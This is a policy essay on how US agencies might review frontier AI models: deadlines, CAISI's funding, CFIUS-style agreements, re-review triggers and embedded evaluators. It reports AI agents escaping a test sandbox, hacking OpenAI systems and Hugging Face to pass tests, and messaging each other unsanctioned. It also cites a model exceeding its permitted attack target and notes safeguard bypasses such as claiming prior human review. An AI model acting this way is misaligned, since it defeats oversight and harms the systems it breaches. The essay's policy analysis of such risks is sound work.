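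Keeping a model off the market until officials finished would protect the public from models that had not been fully reviewed. But it would also remove the agency's main reason to hurry and give a hostile official an easy way to hurt a company by doing nothing. Congress could instead base the default on how easily officials could correct a mistake. After a missed deadline, the developer could offer hosted access, but could not publish the weights until a short, final extension had run out. The developer should also have to disclose that the review was unfinished.

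**Early access during training** would let officials do much of the work before the company is ready to launch. Executive Order 14409 already allows a developer to ask about a model still in development. Suppose Larkfield plans to finish training on 1 March and then spend a month on its own safety tests. If government testers also start on 1 March, a 30-day review adds no delay. If they start in February, they can try out their tools on an unfinished version.

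However, a model can gain abilities late in its development, so early results may not hold for the version that is released. Early access would also reveal a company's product plans to officials months in advance and give more people a chance to steal the model. A small lab would find it harder to support government testers while its engineers were still training the model.

**Fast tracks** would give less time to models that seem less risky. The precedent is the short CFIUS declaration. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations within the 30-day assessment. In 36 other cases it asked the companies to file a full notice, which added a review of at least 45 days. An AI fast track would save time only if officials could usually tell in advance which models needed only a short review.

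Reviews could instead work like the Treasury's planned programme for known investors. A developer would supply information about its security and testing once, then update it for each model. This would mainly help the largest labs, which release models often and have staff for the paperwork. A developer's good record also does not fully predict how its next model will behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had long worked with government testers before their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

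**Emergency review** would move much of the work to after the launch. Developers could release hosted models without waiting, and officials would step in when someone reported a serious danger. But this would work only if officials learned of a danger before an attacker used it, and it would fail for published weights. The 72 hours in Rasser's plan may be enough to confirm one jailbreak but not to learn what else a model can do.

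These remedies work better together than alone. A fixed 30-day limit with no restarts would let companies plan their launches, and early access would reduce the delay further. Emergency powers would let officials act on a hosted model even after it had cleared by default. The agency would still need enough testers to handle a month like April 2026.

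## Do the reviewing agencies have the technical expertise?

The federal government employs people who can test a frontier model, but they are few and spread across departments. CAISI, which has the most experience with commercial models, has very little money. The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks and the Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons, but testing AI products is a small part of their work.

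### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer needs to see a model at its strongest. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), performance depends partly on "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that testers put around a model, and testers have to experiment to find the best set-up. A low score can also come from a flawed test question, so testers have to read the record of what the model did, which can run to hundreds of pages. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, so they missed any serious mistake the agent made on the way.

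Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous also takes knowledge of the subject. A chemist can tell whether an answer solves a hard step in making a nerve agent or repeats a textbook, but a software engineer usually can't. Some of the knowledge needed is classified.

In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that people could bypass a model's safeguards by claiming that a human review had already taken place or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

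Finally, a reviewer has to judge whether a proposed fix works. To test a classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, a careful reviewer would try reworded versions of the blocked technique and measure how much harmless work it now refuses.

### Britain's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so the best recent example of a government test is Zero Energy, a simulated cyberattack that two OpenAI models completed for Britain's AI Security Institute. A model has to break into a company network and take it over. In earlier tests the designers had planted a weakness for the model to find, but this time they planted none and had the network's security design reviewed.

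In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so the test depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in usage charges, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in the summer, failed every time.

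A dozen runs of the newest model cost about $2,000 at the median price. Nearly all the effort went into building the network, which took five months. An agency with a 30-day deadline could run a test like this in time only if it had built the test beforehand.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass. Two models now pass on every completed run, so the test can no longer measure further improvement, and the institute will need a harder one. IFP assumed in its cost estimates for CAISI that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That looks too optimistic for cyber tests, so IFP's budget figures may be too low.

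Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no passwords. The test therefore does not show that the models could have broken in from outside. It also does not show that they could evade a security team watching for them. The institute plans to test both outside and inside starting points in the next version, and it believes the models can probably do more than they showed.

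This test ran with the model's safeguards switched off. For an official deciding whether to release open weights, the result is already alarming, because users could remove the safeguards themselves. For hosted access, the official would still need to know whether the safeguards on the public version hold. Outsiders can make that distinction, and allow for the set-up error, only because Britain published its findings.

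### CAISI's record and budget

SecureWorld reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give it early access to their models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could look for security risks. CAISI therefore has a much better start than a new agency would have. But the agreements are voluntary, and the number of assessments does not show how thorough they were.

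CAISI's budget is usually reported as $15 million. According to IFP, this combines $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year with half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over two years. The loan period ended on 30 September. In November, AP reported a yearly allocation of $10 million.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other overheads. If an AI testing centre divided its spending as IFP assumes, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and roughly $0.7 million of computing. The comparison with Britain uses these estimates and the AI Security Institute's figures about itself.

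| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Enough money for about 22 people in all | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Computing | Enough money for about $0.7 million a year | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing |
| Publication | Had stopped publishing assessments by August 2026 | Published a test of a new model in December 2026 |

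The British institute has also had longer to build its tests without interruption. Its first public report drew on two years of work in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The gap may widen because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October, over an unspecified number of years.

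The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. IFP estimates that basic evaluations and standards would cost about that much, and that everything the administration has assigned to the centre would cost at least $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the enlarged centre it proposes would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. If IFP is right, CAISI's current funding is less than half of what even basic work requires.

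CAISI has managed partly because companies such as OpenAI lend it their experts during tests. Help from the people who built a model makes a test faster and often better. But it also lets a company under review affect the quality of the review, and a company in a dispute with the government might send fewer people.

### Who runs CAISI

The centre also has a leadership problem that money would not solve. In spring 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Four days later he was out, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

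The concern about Burns was legitimate, since a director could favour a former employer. But most people who know frontier models well learned about them at a handful of companies. Britain accepts that risk, and the chief technology officer of its institute used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Requiring officials to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving their former employers would deal with the conflict, whereas refusing to hire them would also lose their expertise.

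In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

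AP reports that some critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being near the President could bring it prominence and money. Both could happen. Better-funded testers would produce better findings, but the public couldn't tell whether decisions followed those findings unless CAISI started publishing again. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would give the centre some protection.

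### The NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security

The NSA, which runs the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, is the obvious agency to judge a model's hacking ability. Its staff attack and defend networks as their job and have the necessary security clearances. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are or how many models the NSA could test at once.

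The weapons reviews in Gottheimer's bill fall outside the NSA's main work, so the agency would need to get weapons expertise from elsewhere. IFP expects that CAISI would also use outside expertise, building its weapons tests with the Energy Department or Homeland Security.

The Energy Department's laboratories designed America's nuclear weapons and own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their largest AI project, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up scientific research. Its director, Darío Gil, said "we are limited by funding" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Both chambers of Congress have rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The laboratories could certainly help with reviews, but Congress would probably have to fund that work to keep it from competing with projects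 they already consider short of money.

IFP reports that CISA, which shares the lead under the executive order, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Without access, CISA could not test the model itself. CISA is better funded than CAISI; MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for it in 2027. The proposed increase alone, $77 million, is close to the whole budget that IFP recommends for CAISI.

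The government's readiness is hardest to assess in biology, because the 2026 reviews had a cyber threshold, so no agency had to show that it could judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Outside evaluators

Private testing groups could supply some of the missing staff. They pay better than the government, hire faster and already work with the labs. IFP notes that industry is very good at measuring models' general ability, and that people outside government can do much of the research on backdoors and attacks on models.

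AI labs currently control the testing of their own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. AP adds that the labs can limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes assessments by the British institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group, but they take up about four of the first 70 pages. Most of the rest covers OpenAI's own tests.

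A developer's tests are still useful evidence, because the company knows its model best and can run more tests than any agency. A reviewer can repeat a sample of those tests and spend most of its time on what the company did not try.

The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund outside evaluators. Accreditation alone would confirm only their competence. They would be most independent if the clearinghouse also chose the evaluator for each model, because an evaluator with no client to please has less reason to soften its findings.

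Gottheimer and Third Way both cited clearances as a weakness of private testers, and this problem is harder to solve. Clearances matter most for testing weapons risks, so Congress could divide the work. Accredited firms could test models' general ability, their ability to carry out ordinary software attacks, and their safeguards, while cleared government staff handled chemical, biological and nuclear questions. The firms could report that a safeguard failed without knowing which pathogen worried the government.

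*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care. It found security gaps more often where a regime lacked capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks, or enforcement. The paper covers how labs protect their systems, which is easier to audit than what a model can do. Even so, its strictest design for AI includes the government's own attempts to break into company systems, along with audits and inspections. A government that relied wholly on private evaluators would also struggle to notice when one of them was doing poor work.

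The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre, the same kind of body that Liu would use as an assessor. It argues that no existing federal body has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. Such a centre could pay more than the civil service, but it would take years to build and so could not supply the reviewers needed now.

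### Borrowed staff and developer fees

Other agencies could lend staff to CAISI. An Energy Department chemist, for example, would already have a clearance, knowledge of weapons and colleagues to consult. But Romney's bill sets a minimum of only eight people, and agencies may not lend their best. IFP considers loans and similar arrangements piecemeal and insufficient even for its cheaper version of CAISI.

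Developers could also pay for reviews. The Food and Drug Administration already charges drug companies more than $4 million for a major application, and CFIUS charges up to $300,000 for its largest deals. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the White House requested and used fees to raise its budget to $84 million, developers would pay about $1.4 million per model with 40 covered models a year, or $11.4 million with only five.

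OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford either sum, but a non-profit publishing open weights could not, so the fee would have to depend on the developer's revenue. Fees create a milder conflict of interest than private auditing does, because a company that dislikes the result cannot switch regulators. Critics of the FDA still worry that dependence on fees makes it too eager to please industry. Congress could reduce that risk by setting fees in law and charging them regardless of the outcome. Fee revenue will vary with the number of covered models each year, so ordinary funding should pay for the permanent staff.

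### Would a committee pool expertise?

When the Treasury picks lead agencies for a CFIUS case, it can choose ones that know the industry, such as the Defense Department for a company that makes missile parts or the Justice Department for a telephone network. Under Executive Order 11858, which sets many of the committee's procedures, a member agency that wants to place conditions on a deal must first describe the security risk in writing and propose measures to address it. These rules give the most influence to departments with something specific to contribute.

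But agencies without technical expertise would still vote. Suppose a committee with CFIUS's nine voting members reviewed Larkfield's model, which helped a trained chemist with a nerve agent. Commerce could test the classifier through CAISI, and Energy or Homeland Security could supply chemists. The State Department and the U.S. Trade Representative would learn what the model could do from the others' reports. If the Trade Representative opposed a ban for fear of helping foreign competitors, the disagreement could send the case to the President, who would receive the views of nine departments and offices, perhaps three of them based on tests.

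The other members can help answer questions on which a chemist has no special expertise, such as whether an ally will object to losing access or how a delay would affect trade. The danger is that a department without testers will dispute a technical finding because it dislikes the policy that would follow.

Current practice tends to involve senior officials but not testers. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, includes the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The force coordinates policy and does not review models. The personnel director could still help the reviewing agencies recruit experts, because federal hiring and pay rules are among the obstacles. IFP calculates that a senior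 researcher would need to be paid more than the ordinary civil service maximum of about $195,000.

A better model is the role of the Director of National Intelligence in CFIUS, who supplies the threat analysis but does not vote. CAISI could do the same in an AI review, combining its own tests with those of the NSA and the weapons laboratories in one technical assessment. Members could debate how to respond to the findings, but would have to submit written evidence to dispute them. This would give CAISI a great deal of influence over the result, so its director would need protection from dismissal for an unwelcome finding. The President can remove the Director of National Intelligence at will, and in 2026 CAISI's director held the job for only four days.

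## Can a one-time clearance cover a model that keeps changing?

Even a well-staffed agency would test one version of a model, with one set of tools, over a few weeks. CFIUS can rely on a one-time review because a purchase happens once. A foreign fund that buys 10 percent of a company still owns 10 percent a year later unless it does another deal, and the committee can review that deal too. An AI developer keeps training its model after launch, gives it new tools and sells it to new kinds of customers, often without changing the model's name.

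### What can change after the test

Two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview performed very differently on a simulated attack on a company network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the 32-step test, which would take a human about 20 hours. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version that AISI later got access to finished in 6 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that jumps in ability "do not always require new model releases".

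With only ten attempts, chance would give the newer version a lead this large nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. Its success on the second attack makes chance a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combines many cyber tests, also describes an early internal version and a much stronger one from April. Anthropic gave outside organizations the April version, so a reviewer who had tested only the early one would have underestimated the model people were using.

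The software around a model can matter as much as its training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With software that also kept the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9 percent. On the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent.

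OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. OpenAI wanted its models to look good, but ARC Prize's own runs later confirmed the effect on Astra.

A better set-up may help less with hacking than with puzzle games. But AISI found that a model's results on simulated network attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. A customer with more money or better software than the reviewers may therefore get more out of the same model.

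### The Hugging Face incident

Some dangers arise before there is a release to review. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. The AI agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then Hugging Face, largely to find ways to pass the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

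Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs of trouble that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

A release review would not have covered the research model, and reviewers would not normally have inspected the test environment, the company's monitoring or the way one team passed warnings to another. Government testers could have noticed something in GPT-5.6 Sol, which they studied shortly before its public launch on 9 July. But they would have needed a test for this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI built its own only after the incident.

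OpenAI's new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Reviewers could now use a similar test before a release. But a perfect score on a test based on one incident would not show how a model behaves in a different situation, including inside a lab that is testing it with few safeguards.

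### One model, four updates

Suppose that Gottheimer's bill is law and that Larkfield, the imaginary lab, launches its model on 1 June 2027. The NSA has reviewed the model, and Larkfield has added the classifier that reads whole conversations. Over the next year the company makes four changes:

- **August, spreadsheet training.** Larkfield trains the model a little more on office work. Its dangerous abilities stay the same.
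- **October, memory.** Larkfield leaves the weights alone but adds software that lets the model remember its reasoning during long tasks. It becomes much better at simulated network attacks.
- **January, chemistry access.** Larkfield relaxes the classifier for 30 drug companies whose chemists are tired of refusals.
- **April, retraining.** Larkfield uses a new training method that takes 2 × 10^25 operations, about 7 percent of the original amount. The model improves at almost everything, including cyberattacks.

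In February Larkfield also runs cyber tests on a research model that it never plans to sell.

### Reviewing the model again

Gottheimer's bill would require another NSA review after what MeriTalk calls "substantial modifications". The Commerce Department would probably have to decide what counts as substantial. Four possible definitions would give very different results for Larkfield.

| Update | More than 10% extra training | Any change to the weights | A set rise in dangerous ability | Weaker safeguards for some users |
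|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet training | No review | Review | No review | No review |
| Memory | No review | No review | Review | No review |
| Chemistry access | No review | No review | No review | Review |
| Retraining | No review | Review | Review | No review |

Measuring extra training would miss all four of Larkfield's updates, though it looks like the most objective test and the abandoned diffusion rule used a version of it for models built on open weights. It is also hard to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a company should count the computing it uses to generate training data or to repeat work after a training run fails. If a model kept learning while customers used it, training would also be hard to separate from use. Companies would have an incentive to answer these questions in whatever way kept them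 under the limit.

Requiring a review for any change to the weights would be simple, but it would send the spreadsheet training to the NSA and exempt the memory update. A rule based on ability comes closest to the danger, but somebody has to measure the ability after each change. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company may avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers regulation. Congress could reduce that temptation by requiring a fixed set of tests after every update and letting officials repeat some of them.

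The best trigger would cover both a rise in dangerous ability and any weakening of safeguards. Larkfield would then need three more reviews in its first year. At 30 days each, they would take 90 days, or 180 if every review were extended, and would add to the agency's queue. Some could be much narrower than the first review. For the chemistry access, testers would need to check only the relaxed classifier and how Larkfield verifies the 30 companies.

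A rule from medical device law could avoid some repeat reviews. Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to include a plan for future changes in their applications, and changes that follow the plan do not need a new clearance. The NSA could likewise approve the spreadsheet training in advance, on the condition that the model's scores on agreed cyber and weapons tests did not rise. But Larkfield could check this only if it had the tests, and the NSA may want to keep them secret. In that case the agency would have to run the tests for Larkfield or write a version it could share.

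None of these triggers would cover the research model that Larkfield tests in February, because the company never deploys it.

### CFIUS agreements as supervision

CFIUS can use mitigation agreements to address risks that continue after a deal closes. An agreement may require a company to get the government's consent before it moves its data or gives the foreign investor more rights. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, some companies must also accept a government-approved security officer or board observer. The agencies that monitor these agreements can demand regular reports, inspect sites, order outside audits and talk to the company's security staff.

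An agreement of this kind could cover most of the changes Larkfield made that year. Suppose the company promised in May 2027 to keep a classifier at least as good as the one the NSA had tested, give 30 days' notice before adding tools or memory, ask permission before relaxing safeguards, and report smaller changes every three months. Larkfield would list the spreadsheet training in its next report. Officials would hear about the memory update in September and could test it before customers got it. The chemistry access would need their approval. But if the agreement didn't mention retraining, Larkfield could argue in April that it only had to include it in a quarterly report.

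CFIUS seldom seems to make major changes to its agreements after companies sign them. In 2025 it materially modified four and ended 23. Some agreements may be flexible enough not to need amending, but a fast-moving AI developer could need nearly as many amendments in a year as CFIUS made to all its agreements in 2025.

Monitoring also appears limited. The number of agreements fell only slightly in 2025, but the agencies cut their site visits from 79 to 40, or about one for every six agreements, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials found violations during a number of the visits. CFIUS does not appear to have imposed any penalties, according to A&O Shearman, though Pillsbury cautions that it may have done so without disclosing them. Enforcement looked much tougher in 2023, when CFIUS issued four penalties for breaches, twice as many as in all its earlier history, according to Morrison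 Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report*.

Staffing explains part of this. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2024 that officials at several CFIUS member agencies said their staffing levels affected their monitoring. The committee had never coordinated hiring for monitoring.

The administration also wants fewer open-ended agreements. In its February 2025 investment policy, it said it prefers "concrete actions" that companies can complete by a set time. That makes sense for a buyer that has to sell one sensitive factory, but an AI developer's duties would have to last as long as it kept changing its model. CFIUS was already using agreements less before that policy. According to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*, about 15 percent of cases required mitigation in 2023, and the committee cleared about 8 percent with mitigation in 2024.

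Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so an AI agency could do better than CFIUS by assigning a permanent team to each firm.

### Regulating the developer

In a paper written shortly before Ball joined the Trump White House, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose focusing regulation on companies rather than individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Lawmakers could choose another figure, but they would have to revise it less often than a definition of a dangerous model, since companies change more slowly than their products.

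One argument for supervising AI developers is that they resemble banks. It makes sense for regulators to approve each drug, because a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight. A hosted AI model is more like the account, since the developer can change it or weaken its safeguards at any time.

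Under their plan, a developer would report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or selling, and on the tests it had run. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk. The duty would be the same whether or not Larkfield's April retraining had produced a new model, so nobody would have to decide that question. The reports would also cover the February research model.

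Supervising the company would also cover risks that no test of a model can reveal. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a lab's models contained. A company might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it. As an example of strict supervision, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and are constantly inspected, but they do not endorse any particular level of supervision.

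The incident at OpenAI shows a weakness in relying on reports, since a developer can report only the dangers it recognizes. If OpenAI had owed the government a quarterly report on 1 June 2026, it could have included what its team saw in late May. But the managers who dealt with the July problem did not understand what those observations meant, so the company might well have left them out. Disclosure does not stop a test that is already under way, so officials would also need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

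Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious among so few firms. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies far behind the frontier, whose spending would fall below the threshold. Specialized biological models would still need their own rule.

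Some supervision of whole companies has already begun without a law requiring it. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, announced plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity". According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and OpenAI began training in May and June the model behind the July break-in. An outside check of internal models can therefore miss what a lab builds next.

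### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators would close the gap left by a one-time clearance because they could keep examining a model as it changes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's, and New Jersey 101.5 reported that Anthropic's offer included desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

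OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

At Larkfield, an embedded team could try out the memory software in September while engineers were still building it. It could ask who had approved the chemistry access and follow the retraining week by week instead of first seeing the finished model in April. In February it could watch the research model's tests and read the agents' records. An evaluator might have recognized the May warnings at OpenAI, though OpenAI's own staff saw some of them and did not stop the work. An outsider's main advantage is a duty to report bad news that could delay a colleague's project.

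Like other private testers, however, embedded evaluators depend on the labs to appoint them and give them access. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly.

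What evaluators may publish is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over it. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. The companies have a real concern, since an evaluator who works at two labs could carry secrets between them. But the information a lab most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be what explains a danger.

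A lab can also narrow an investigation by choosing its dates. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the July break-in, it limited them to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had first appeared in May. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

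CFIUS's practice offers a partial remedy. When it places a security officer or monitor in a company, the government can approve the person, and agreements can require disclosure of conflicts of interest to the agencies in charge. Congress could apply the same terms to embedded evaluators, bar a lab from dismissing them without the agency's consent, and require them to report serious dangers to the agency and the lab at the same time. Under those rules, if Larkfield's research agents left their test environment one night in February, officials could hear about it the next morning. With a purely voluntary evaluator, they might have to wait until Larkfield had decided what to redact and a report was published.
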